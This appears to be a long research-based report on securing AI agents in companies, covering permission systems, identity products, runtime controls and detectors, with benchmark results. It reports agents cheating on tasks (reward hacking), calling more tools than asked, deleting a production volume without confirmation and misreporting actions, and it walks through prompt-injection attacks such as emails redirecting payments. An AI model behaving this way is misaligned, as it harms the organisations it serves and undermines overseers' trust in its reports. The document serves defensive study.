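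Cyera sells controls for agents, and it claims, without case-by-case analysis, that the controls it recommends would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. The study is much better evidence for the modest conclusion that agents have damaged company systems many times without an attacker, and that in the cases that became public they often did it by deleting something. According to Halamish and Tokarev, almost all of the deletions involved a coding agent that could run destructive commands without confirmation.

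### Tests of agents that nobody attacks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose attack results appeared earlier, also tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a passing result without doing the work. For example, an agent told to match every invoice to an order might mark them all as matched without checking them. Gray Swan ran 20 models in the same 25 scenarios and reported the average share of runs in which each model cheated.

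The share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. It was 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. A company can therefore greatly reduce this risk without a security product by choosing a different model.

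Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training, when developers reward them for passing a check that they can pass without doing the task. It also warns that even a low rate of cheating is a concern, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day (TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). At a rate of 0.8 per cent, a company whose agents met 1,000 such opportunities a day would get about eight false results a day. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes it hard for a buyer to tell how closely the scenarios resemble its own work.

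*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do more than the user asked, whereas agents that cheat do less than the task requires. If a customer asks a banking agent for the balance of a current account, one tool call is enough, but the agent may also fetch the transaction history and card details. The researchers wrote 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and email, with six tools available in each area. For each request, they identified the smallest set of tools that could fulfil it. They then divided the number of tools a model called by the number it needed, so a ratio of 1 means no more calls than necessary.

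All seven models called more tools than needed, averaging from 1.18 times as many for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed needed tools more often than any other model, so its low ratio is poor evidence of restraint. Wording made the biggest difference. Each task had precise, moderate and vague versions that needed the same tools. Models called almost exactly as many tools as necessary for the precise requests but 2.7 times as many for the vague ones.

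Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Let θ be the probability that the task needs a certain tool, c⁺ the cost of calling a tool that turns out to be unnecessary, and c⁻ the cost of leaving out one that was needed. The expected cost of calling the tool is (1 − θ)c⁺, and the expected cost of leaving it out is θc⁻. Calling is the better choice whenever

θ > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻)

If leaving out a needed tool counts as nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10 per cent chance of being useful. When a request is vague, many tools meet that threshold. The researchers fitted this account to the results afterwards and do not claim that models make this calculation. Still, the account suggests why an agent trained mainly to finish tasks would look at more than it needs.

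The test measures unnecessary access to private data, not destructive actions such as deleting a database, and it included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also relies on a very literal interpretation of each request. People who judged 340 of the extra calls considered 71.2 per cent unwanted, but they thought the user would have liked 11.8 per cent, so an assistant that never looked beyond the literal request would annoy many of its users.

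Giving the models extra instructions had mixed results. On the moderate and vague requests, telling them to justify each planned call raised the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42, apparently because a model that has written down a reason treats the call as justified. Telling them to also remove calls they could not justify lowered the ratio to 1.68, but they then left out more of the tools they needed.

A list of permitted tools worked much better. When the prompt named exactly the tools required, the average ratio across all requests fell to 0.96, and the models still called 95 per cent of the tools they needed. But when the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the number of unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion. An approximate list therefore gives limited protection, and writing an exact one requires knowing which tools the task will need before the agent starts.

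## Can identity and permission products hold an agent to its task?

Identity and permission products control an agent's credentials, not the text it reads, so they can stop an action without recognising an attack. They are good at removing access that a task does not need, but much weaker when the agent misuses access that the task does need. To catch such misuse, someone first has to write down what the task allows in a form that a payment system can check.

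### How agents get access today

The simplest method is an API key, a long password that a developer creates once and copies into the agent's settings. Anyone who holds the key can use it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the system receiving the key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. If three programs share a key, the log records them all under one name.

An agent can also work through a person's login, as the agents that published screenshots on GitHub did. It can then do whatever that person can do, and the log records its actions as that person's. If the invoice agent pays a bill under a clerk's login, an investigator cannot tell from the payment log whether the agent or the clerk paid it.

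OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application limited access without sharing a password. Once the person approves a request, the application receives a token to present with each call. The token carries scopes, which are permissions such as sending email, and the company can revoke it without changing anyone's password. But a scope for sending email doesn't specify the task, the permitted recipients or the chain of agents that led to the message.

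| Means of access | What the log usually shows | What it hides | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | The key or the account it belongs to | Which program used the key, and for whom | Replace the key in every program that uses it |
| A person's login | The person | Whether the person or the agent acted | Lock the person out too, or change the password |
| OAuth token | The application, and often the user who approved it | The task, and whether the action was part of it | Revoke the application's token |

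### The theft of Drift's tokens

OAuth tokens are safer than shared keys, but a thief can still do a lot of damage with a stolen one. Many companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to their customer records at Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's finding that thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The thieves then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data storage service Snowflake, any of which could let them into other systems.

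Google's team knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known use. Eight days later, Google warned that the theft went beyond Salesforce and told Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Salesforce's core platform received valid tokens and returned the data they covered. The platform had no flaw. A prompt scanner would have had no malicious prompt to detect, because nobody had to trick the chat agent.

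The thieves also took tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts that a company had specifically connected to Drift, which shows the value of a narrow token. Shorter token lifetimes would have helped less than they might seem to, because the thieves had also stolen refresh tokens, which an application uses to get a new access token when the old one expires.

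### A separate identity and a short-lived token

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose a more careful arrangement. They work for six companies, including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta. They wrote the document as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft combines existing standards instead of inventing new ones. For the invoice agent, the arrangement would work roughly like this:

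1. The company gives the agent exactly one identifier, which no person or other program shares.
2. When the agent starts, the platform checks the software and the machine it runs on, then issues a credential that soon expires. The harness keeps the credential, and the model never has access to it.
3. The accounts manager signs in and approves the agent's access. The company's identity service issues a token that names both the agent and the manager.
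4. The harness presents the token to the payment system, which checks both names and the permissions before it acts.
5. If several programs inside the payment system handle the payment, they exchange the token for one tied to that transaction. Nobody can reuse the new token for a different payment or a larger amount.
6. If the manager leaves or the agent starts behaving suspiciously, the identity service notifies the connected systems, which must stop accepting the old authorisation without undue delay.

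The log then has to record the agent, the person it acted for, the action it requested and whether the system allowed it, so that a reviewer can tell whether the clerk or the agent paid the bill.

The arrangement also addresses some of the earlier incidents. Most of the credential formats in the draft are tied to a secret key, so a thief who copied a credential without its key could not use it. Under the draft, PocketOS would have had to keep its cloud token out of the project's files, because an agent's model reads them. The draft also rejects a common shortcut, in which a person clicks "approve" in the agent's window and the agent continues with the same broad credential. The approval counts only after the identity service turns it into a grant that other systems can verify.

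The hardest part comes between steps 2 and 3, when somebody has to turn "pay this week's invoices" into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues explicitly leave that out of scope. The standard is also unfinished. One of the task force's working groups adopted the draft and, by September 2026, had replaced it with a successor.

### What the identity products add

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is the easiest of these products to assess because its manuals are detailed. A company first creates a blueprint, a template for agents of one type, and then creates individual agent identities from it. The blueprint holds the credentials and uses them to obtain tokens for its agents, which have none of their own. An agent that works unattended gets a token in its own name. An agent working for a signed-in employee exchanges the employee's token for one that lets it act on that person's behalf. Microsoft's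 *Agent OAuth flows* describes this exchange, which requires the employee's consent.

Blueprints make it practical to manage hundreds of agents. Microsoft lets an administrator apply an access policy to all of a blueprint's agents at once, or disable the blueprint so that none of them can authenticate. But blueprints can also give agents too much access. If an administrator marks an application's permissions as inheritable, every agent made from the blueprint receives whatever the administrator grants for that application. If a company makes its invoice agent and its payroll agent from one blueprint, the invoice agent could get access to salaries. Anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials can also try to obtain tokens for all of its agents.

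Microsoft explained in mid-2026 that Entra's audit logs do not distinguish agents from other identities by default. An agent identity appears in the same category as ordinary applications, and an agent with its own user account appears as a user. An administrator can look up each identifier to find out which entries belong to agents, but cannot tell at a glance during an incident.

Cisco's Duo offers short-term permissions for particular tasks or resources, which would hold an agent more closely to its task than an ordinary OAuth scope does. A buyer comparing it with Entra, CrowdStrike's SGNL or Palo Alto Networks' CyberArk should ask how narrow each product's permissions can be. "May use the payment system" and "may pay these five vendors up to €5,000" can both be short-lived and tied to a named employee, but only the second restricts much of what an invoice agent could do wrong. The identity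 product cannot enforce that second permission alone, because the payment system has to be able to apply the vendor list and the limit.

### A grant for the invoice agent

Suppose the company's payment system does understand such limits, and the accounts manager approves this grant for one day's work.

| Term | What the grant allows |
|---|---|
| Identity | The invoice agent, acting for the accounts manager |
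| Reading | The accounts mailbox and the vendor records |
| Payees | Five named vendors, at the bank accounts already in the vendor records |
| Amount | Up to €5,000 a payment and €20,000 in total |
| Duration | From 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. today |
| Everything else | Refused, including changes to vendor records |

This grant blocks some attacks and limits others. The agent can no longer update a vendor's bank details, even if an email contains instructions to do so, which defeats the fraud that Akamai described. The agent also cannot pay an invoice from an unknown company, because that company's account is not in the records. If an attacker imitates a listed vendor and sends sixteen invoices for €5,000 each, the agent can pay at most four, and the company can probably recover the money because it goes to the real vendor's account. Someone who steals the token can use it only until 5 p.m., and only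 to read those records and pay the company's own suppliers.

### What still gets through

The grant does not stop a wrong payment within its limits. If a vendor sends the same invoice twice, or bills €4,800 for work worth €480, the agent can still pay. It can also renew the lapsed subscription if the document-signing service is one of the five vendors. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) reports a pilot test in which an agent with narrow permissions repeated a legitimate payment. The permission restricted the action and the account, but not how often the agent could pay.

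The company can narrow the agent's permission by requiring each payment to include an approved invoice number and allowing only one payment per number. That stops the duplicate payment and the renewal, since nobody approved an invoice for the new subscription term. The agent could still pay the inflated bill if a person approved it by mistake, but the error would then be the approver's.

A leak is harder to prevent when the agent has permission both to read the data and to send the message. Suppose the company also lets the agent answer vendors' questions by email. One vendor asks why its last payment was low, and the agent's reply compares the payment with what the company pays one of that vendor's competitors. The agent may read vendor records and may email that vendor, so both steps pass the permission checks, even though the reply discloses the competitor's prices. Removing either permission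 would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from answering ordinary questions.

Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, where someone can work out a protected fact from several queries that each look harmless. They do not think the old remedies transfer easily, because those were designed for a fixed set of data and numerical questions, whereas an agent combines emails, records and calendars in ordinary language. Systems that track where information came from and where it may go are more promising, but the company has to label its data first.

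Authority can also grow when one agent passes work to another. In an example from the same review, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment system accepts the request and makes the payment. This is Hardy's confused deputy with an extra step, which makes it harder to see that the request started with a stranger.

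A grant can guard against this if each agent gets its authority from the agent before it, and never more than that agent has. The finance agent would then have inherited permission to read but not to pay. This protection fails if the finance agent also has a standing account, because it can use that account instead.

### What the 2026 review found

These gaps extend beyond invoices. Surapani and colleagues screened about 180 works on agents and authorisation, excluding vendors' marketing, and reviewed 89. They set out seven requirements for a sound system and compared existing methods with each. The two main gaps they found were a lack of enforcement at the moment of the tool call and a lack of limits on what an agent can do by combining permitted actions.

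The review also examined the access controls on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms, which can restrict the kinds of tool an agent may call. They do not record which task justifies a call, what the user delegated to the agent, or what the agent read before making the call.

Part of the difficulty is deciding where to put the check. Software close to the model has access to the task and the agent's earlier steps, but an agent may find a way around it. Nobody can get around a check at the payment system, but that system usually receives only a credential and a request. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in several places, with the task's limits passed along to the last one. They acknowledge that the methods for passing those limits along come from a small number of early proposals.

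### Do narrow permissions work when an agent is hijacked?

Most tests run an agent once with a defence and once without, but the model may choose a different action each time, so a better result could be luck. To isolate the effect of permissions, Hagverdiyev's main experiment recorded each request once and sent it unchanged to a service under four kinds of credential. One was a broad token with no limits on actions or files. The other three allowed only what the task needed, and differed in whether the token was tied to a secret key and in which program decided whether to allow the request.

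The experiment tested five small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. After reading hostile text, the models requested something outside their task in 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of those requests. With each of the narrow tokens, it carried out none of them, and it did not refuse any of the 2,463 requests that the task permitted.

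The zero is less impressive than it looks, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. The study defines a harmful action as one that the service carries out even though it is outside the task's permissions. A narrow token that works correctly blocks all such actions, so it should score zero by definition. A researcher who knew each task also wrote its permissions by hand. The experiment does show how often the check was needed, since nearly a third of the models' decisions were outside the permissions. The permissions did not make the models any less likely to be fooled.

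It is still unclear how much work agents leave unfinished because of narrow permissions. After a refusal, the models chose a safe next step in 86 per cent of cases with the ordinary narrow token, but doing nothing counted as safe. In a small extra test on six AgentDojo tasks, the agent completed 9 of 24 clean runs with either kind of token, so the narrow permissions did not reduce completion there. However, because the agent failed more than half of its runs with either token, the test is weak evidence about whether permissions get in the way.

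### Writing the permissions automatically

A company cannot have a researcher write permissions for every request. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, use a language model to do it. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, and writes out what the task allows. Each permission covers a tool, its effect, where each sensitive value must come from, and how many times the agent may use it. Ordinary software then checks every call, and allows it only if four conditions hold:

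allowed = right stage of the task ∧ right tool and effect ∧ permitted values ∧ uses remaining > 0

In one ToolFence example, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and hostile text tells the agent to pay $100 to Mallory instead. The tool and the amount are the same, so a list of permitted tools would let the payment through. ToolFence compares the recipient with the one in the user's request and blocks the payment. For the invoice agent, the permission could require that the bank account come from the vendor record. An attacker then couldn't redirect a payment by putting an account number in an email, however the email was worded.

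Much of ToolFence's protection comes from checking the values. On ASB, a benchmark that includes attacks through an agent's memory, hostile instructions succeeded against Llama 3.3 in 45.4 per cent of cases without a defence and 5.1 per cent with ToolFence. When the researchers switched off only the check on values, the rate rose to 24.0 per cent.

ToolFence's first model may not foresee every step, so if the agent needs a tool that is not on its list, another model reviews the request and may add a permission. Without this review, the list was so restrictive that the agent completed only 35.8 per cent of tasks under attack, fewer than the 40.1 per cent it completed with no defence. With the full system, it completed 44.3 per cent.

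But the reviewing model is also the weak point. The system enforces existing permissions strictly but is much easier to mislead about new ones. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the work, and the reviewer may then approve it. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread their instructions over many records, Qwen3-max was still successfully attacked 29.4 per cent of the time.

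### Permissions that shrink as they are passed on

In *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), people write the permissions in advance for a whole application instead of a single request. In the paper's banking example, a permission to send money covers one payment, lasts 30 seconds, and is available only after the agent has checked the balance. A trusted source, such as the user's request, must also support the choice of recipient. The system refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content.

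Applying that rule to an invoice agent takes some care, because everything the agent learns about an invoice arrives in an email from outside. The company would have to mark the bank account in its vendor records as trusted and leave the email untrusted. To check amounts as well, it would need a trusted record of them, such as its list of approved invoices.

AgentCap handles the second agent by limiting what a permission can become. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further times the permission can be passed on. If the first agent's permission has these values, the second agent's permission, marked with a prime, must satisfy

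a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

A permission to read invoices can therefore never become a permission to pay them. Because d falls at every step, the chain must end. In controlled tests, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to enlarge a permission or use it in an unrelated session. However, the conditions compare each agent's permission only with the one it came from, so a company that splits work among several agents would still want its payment system to keep a running total.

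AgentCap can also forbid an agent from holding two permissions at once, such as access to sensitive data and a way to send messages outside the company. This directly addresses the combined actions that Surapani and colleagues identified as a gap, but it is a rather blunt restriction, because an agent that answers vendors' questions from vendor records needs both permissions.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with and without each system, and how much each system reduced the agent's completion of ordinary tasks when nobody attacked it. MCPTox tests hostile tool descriptions. The systems faced different attacks and protected different models, so the rows do not show which system is better.

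| System and model | Benchmark | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Fewer clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 2.0 points |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | ASB | 40.2% | 4.2% | 4.3 points |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 points |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 1.3 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
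| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0.0% | 7.2 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0.0% | 5.9 points |

For most companies, these large reductions would justify the lost work where an agent can move money. But with a loss of 7.2 points, an agent given 1,000 tasks would finish 72 fewer of them, and somebody would have to do those by hand. Suresh and Gao also wrote their policies after reading the descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. A company does not have a complete list of next month's tasks, so its policies would probably fit less well and either block more work or allow more harm.

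Speed is a smaller concern. AgentCap's checks each take less than a fifth of a millisecond. ToolFence, which sometimes has to consult a model, raised the average task time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, an earlier system that isolates untrusted data more strictly, took 81.7 seconds on the same tasks.

### Who decides what the task allows?

All of these systems enforce a description of the task, so an error in that description can let an attack through. Li and colleagues found that ToolFence let through 5 of 84 unauthorised payment requests in AgentDojo's banking tasks. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. The recipient matched the request exactly, so ToolFence had no basis for blocking them. The invoice agent's grant would fail in the same way if a clerk believed a fraudulent email about a supplier's new bank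 account and updated the vendor record.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) measured how precise such descriptions are. Their system turns each request into a short-lived certificate that can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 dated yesterday, the certificate rules out an entry of 2,350 or one with another date. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete one, the system issues one certificate for the search and, after the user has chosen the record, another for the deletion.

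In 306 trials with real models, the system completed no unsafe action. But it accepted proposals that went beyond the request, at rates of 9 to 27 per cent depending on the model, and held them as drafts for review. Holding them is safe only if the reviewer notices the problem, and Microsoft's testers found approvers easy to wear down. Zhu and Wang could remove the excess with stricter certificates, but the agent then completed much less of its work.

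An accounts department is better placed than most to solve this problem, because it already keeps a list of approved invoices with the vendor, amount and number for each. The company can generate the agent's permissions from that list without using a model to interpret anything. There is no such list for a coding agent told to fix a failing test, because nobody knows which files and commands it will need until it has found the fault. PocketOS's agent was doing this kind of work when it went looking for a token.

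## Can products that check each action stop a harmful one in time?

Runtime action controls let a company decide on each action when a coding agent proposes it, which is useful because nobody can list in advance everything the agent will need to do. These controls do not depend on finding hostile text. One of them could therefore have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which involved none, if it had intercepted the request before it went out and identified the volume as holding production data.

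### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a coding agent working in staging tries to fix a problem by deleting a cloud storage volume, as PocketOS's agent did. The company has a control that checks every command before it runs.

1. The model returns a tool call asking the harness to run a command that would send the deletion request to the cloud provider. The harness pauses and passes the call to the control.
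2. The control gathers context. The harness supplies the task, the agent's name and the employee responsible for it, and the command contains the volume's identifier. The control looks up the volume with the cloud provider and finds that a production database uses it.
3. The control applies the company's rules. An agent may delete a staging volume that it created during the same task. Any other deletion in staging needs a person's approval, and no agent may delete anything in production.
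4. The last rule applies, so the control blocks the call. The harness reports the refusal to the model, which has to find another way to finish the task.
5. The control logs the agent, the employee, the proposed command, the rule and the decision.

The outcome depends on the lookup in step 2. PocketOS's agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A control that relied on the agent's description would have treated the request as a staging deletion and at most asked somebody to approve it. That person would have needed to find out what the volume held.

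### Where the check can sit

This check can also run outside the harness. The table compares six enforcement points for an agent that sends its deletion request directly to the cloud provider.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it misses | Would it stop the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | The prompt and each tool call, before the call runs | Agents without hooks; what a script does once it has started | Yes, if a rule covers direct requests to the provider |
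| MCP gateway | Tool calls made through MCP | Terminal commands, local files and direct requests | No, because the request does not use MCP |
| Network gateway | Traffic to models and outside services | Actions on the computer itself; often the user's request | Only if it can read the request and recognise a deletion |
| Sensor on the computer | Programs, files and connections | The reason for an action; agents on other companies' servers | Only if it can tell what the request will do |
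| Sandbox | Which files, destinations and credentials the agent can use | Whether a permitted action suits the task | Yes, if it keeps the token or the provider out of reach |
| Target application | Every request, whichever route it took | The task, and what the agent read beforehand | Yes, by refusing or delaying it |

A hook is a separate program that the harness runs at set points, such as before it sends a prompt, and it can change or block what passes through. Cursor and Claude Code added hooks in late 2025. *ADR*, by Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different group from ToolFence's developers, describes how engineers at Uber use them. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* explains that the company's hook can stop a dangerous tool call before it runs, and that a customer installs it by adding text to Claude Code's settings file. The customer then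 has to prevent developers and their agents from removing it.

A hook checks the command but not everything the command sets off. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, the kernel (the core of the operating system) records about seven processes for every action that an agent logs. A sensor can record all seven but may not show why they ran. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a support ticket but reads the computer's login keys and sends a web request. Ordinary endpoint detection records the file access and the connection, but only the user's prompt shows that neither was part of the task.

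Gateways are easier to install, but the Uber team decided against relying on one. Li and colleagues say that a gateway requires changes to the agents' software, does not work with answers that arrive a piece at a time, and captures only part of the context. Cisco, by contrast, routes all of an agent's tool traffic through an MCP gateway "to eliminate blind spots", according to Help Net Security's *Cisco builds security framework for safe enterprise adoption of AI agents* (2026).

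NordLayer's case of the exposed passwords is a good argument against relying on the gateway alone. Blocking the MCP connection did not protect that company because the coding assistant was still permitted to read the configuration file directly, and an MCP gateway cannot control an agent's access to local files. Cisco's gateway can therefore remove blind spots only if a company also closes other routes that bypass it, for example with a sandbox that limits which files the agent can open.

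The target application is the only point that every route passes through, so Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a strong control. But most companies cannot change how their cloud provider or payment system works, so they can only buy controls for earlier points on the route.

### What six products can block

CrowdStrike launched Falcon Guardian in September. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian*, the product combines three enforcement points: the sensor on the computer, inspection of the computer's network traffic, and hooks inside coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It joins the records from all three, so an investigator can trace a prompt to the files and programs it affected. Customers can also decide which types of agent may run at all. CrowdStrike's documents are inconsistent about Linux, which runs many of the servers where companies put agents. In its launch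 post, CrowdStrike (2026) included Linux among the systems on which Guardian finds agents, but the product page lists it as coming soon.

Sysdig AI Defense takes account of what an agent's credentials can reach. It treats reading a test environment's credential as noise and reading the key that administers production as an incident. At PocketOS, a rule like this could have paused the agent when it opened the file with the account-wide token, before it sent any deletion request. The product can allow an action, hold it for approval or block it, and it kills the process if a forbidden action gets past the first check. It also compares the agent's log with the kernel's record. Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, argues that an agent can misreport a tool call but cannot rewrite what it did to the system.

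SentinelOne's new product can require approval for high-risk tools and block known bad actions. It can also stop one agent in the middle of an action while the rest of the workflow continues, Help Net Security reports. The product also compares what someone asked for with what the agent did and flags any gap for analysts, but this check helps most after the agent has acted.

Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*, a directory that lists its own lab tests as pending, describes the other three products. Obsidian Security separates the decision about an action from its enforcement. Its policy engine receives the proposed action with details of the user and the application, and returns allow, block or, where the connected system supports it, require approval. A small program beside a coding agent or the customer's own gateway can request a decision from the engine. Since 10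 November, Obsidian has also offered a proxy that checks MCP tool calls and keeps the application's token out of the agent's software.

NVIDIA's OpenShell is free, open-source software that runs each agent in its own sandbox. A policy file lists the files, system calls, network destinations and credentials that the agent may use, and the agent never receives the real credentials. Cisco plans to use OpenShell as the sandbox for DefenseClaw. OpenShell could have kept PocketOS's agent away from a token in an unrelated file if the policy excluded that file, but it cannot hide a token that a developer left in a folder the agent needs.

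Cisco's Project Quarry searches records of what agents did for attacks that take several steps, using rules that describe those steps. Cisco released it as open source on 28 October and says that AI Defense already uses it in production. Someone could write a rule to find an agent that takes a screenshot of an internal page and then creates a public repository, two actions that each looked harmless on their own in the GitHub leaks. But searching past actions cannot undo them, so a company using Quarry still needs another control to stop the upload.

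| Product | Can block beforehand | Detects or records afterwards | Not covered, or still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian | Prompts and tool calls in supported coding agents; unapproved types of agent | The chain from prompt to system actions | Cloud workloads, Kubernetes, managed agent platforms; Linux unclear; warnings based on an agent's normal behaviour |
| Sysdig AI Defense | Actions that break a rule, including risky credential reads | Differences between the agent's log and the kernel's record | No system listed as missing |
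| SentinelOne | Known bad actions; high-risk tools without approval | Gaps between the request and the agent's actions | No system listed as missing |
| Obsidian | Tool calls sent to its engine for a decision | Not described | Applications its proxy does not support; approval on some systems |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Access to anything outside the sandbox policy | Every allowed and refused request | Agents outside the sandbox; harm through permitted access |
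| Cisco Project Quarry | Nothing by itself | Attacks that take several steps | Actions missing from the records it searches |

### Ten months at Uber

None of these vendors has published a test of how often its product stops harmful actions and how often it interrupts harmless ones. Uber's engineers have tested their own system, ADR (agentic detection and response). SentinelOne uses the same abbreviation for its product. The Uber engineers' May 2026 paper covers more than ten months of use on company MacBooks, during which ADR reached over 7,200 computers and handled more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

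A sensor on each computer reads the files in which Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store their histories, and reconstructs the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. It runs once an hour for about 0.2 seconds. GPT-4o then screens every session and dismisses only those that look clearly harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the rest, and can inspect a tool's source code, look up known attack methods and check company policy.

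Before deployment, another part of the system attacks the detector to find its weak points. It changes and combines known attacks, runs them in a sandbox, and gives each a score:

F = ε × σ × τ^1.2

Here ε is how far the attack got, σ is how harmless it looked, and τ is how much damage it could do. The exponent gives extra weight to damage. The next round builds on the highest-scoring attacks, and useful discoveries go into the reference material that Claude consults.

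Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, with 133 MCP servers and an average of 28.5 tool calls per task. They compared ADR with three other systems: LlamaFirewall, Meta's scanner; GuardAgent, which checks an agent's behaviour against 47 security policies; and ALRPHFS, which matches the agent's behaviour against 301 known attack patterns and sends doubtful cases to a language model. They also ran all four systems on tasks from AgentDojo.

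| System | Attacks caught, Uber's benchmark (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | Average time per task | Attacks caught, AgentDojo (of 38) | False alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 18.5 seconds | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 9.2 seconds | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 9.4 seconds | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 93.8 seconds | 37 | 21 |

ADR does best on both sets, but Uber's benchmark favours it because the same team wrote the benchmark and ADR, and organised both around the same list of 17 attack techniques. On AgentDojo, which people outside that team wrote, ALRPHFS raises no more false alarms than ADR, and LlamaFirewall misses only one attack.

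ADR caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused an agent's permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but these misses matter because abused permissions are the hardest for a company to find by other means, since the agent is using a valid credential and a genuine tool.

Some misses also came from the first stage, where GPT-4o evidently dismissed real attacks as harmless. When the researchers sent every task straight to Claude, detection rose from 66.7 to 80.5 per cent, but with two false alarms and an average time of 28.1 seconds. Removing Claude's access to source code lowered detection to 57.1 per cent, while removing the company's written policies made almost no difference.

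The zero in the false-alarm column does not carry over to live use. The test had only 260 harmless tasks, so at the 95 per cent confidence level the true rate could be as high as about 1.1 per cent, or more than 100 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. At Uber, human analysts judged 49 per cent of ADR's alerts to be false and 34 per cent to be real problems. The other 17 per cent were real but harmless, mostly the work of Uber's own security testers. Li and colleagues reply that many of the false alerts were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, such as the analysis of a large codebase, which analysts later cleared. That is a reasonable defence of a system that asks analysts to look, but it would be a poor one for a system that blocked work automatically.

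ADR found hundreds of serious credential exposures, but often after the credential had left the company. The team therefore added a hook that searches each prompt for passwords and tokens before the harness sends it. In hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 credentials, of which 206 were real. This simple pattern search prevented leaks that the two language models could only report. It would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because a search for credentials cannot determine whether a volume should be deleted.

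### Enforcing rules outside the agent

A different approach avoids judging the agent's intentions. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, August 2026) describes a checkpoint between an agent and the systems it uses. The researchers tested a simplified version that anyone can inspect. Their employer, the data company Redpanda, runs a fuller version in production.

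The checkpoint translates each tool call into an operation on a particular record and its fields. It can deny the call, hold it for an outside decision or allow it. It can also change an allowed call, for example by narrowing a search, and remove records or fields from the answer before the model receives them. If an agent could email vendors and read their records, the checkpoint could withhold competitors' prices from the agent so that it could not disclose them in its reply to a vendor.

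The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and the person who builds an agent can only tighten those rules. With deny stricter than hold and hold stricter than permit, the stricter decision always wins. If S stands for the owner's rules and A for the agent's, then

allowed(S and A) ⊆ allowed(S)

so a careless developer cannot give an agent more access than the owner intended. Millstone and colleagues prove this on the assumption that every call goes through the checkpoint and that the owner wrote the rules correctly.

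They tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 71 tasks in imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. Some agents received no rules, some received six data-handling rules in the prompt, and some received those rules and the checkpoint. They counted a failure when protected data reached the model or appeared in its answer, or when a forbidden change went through.

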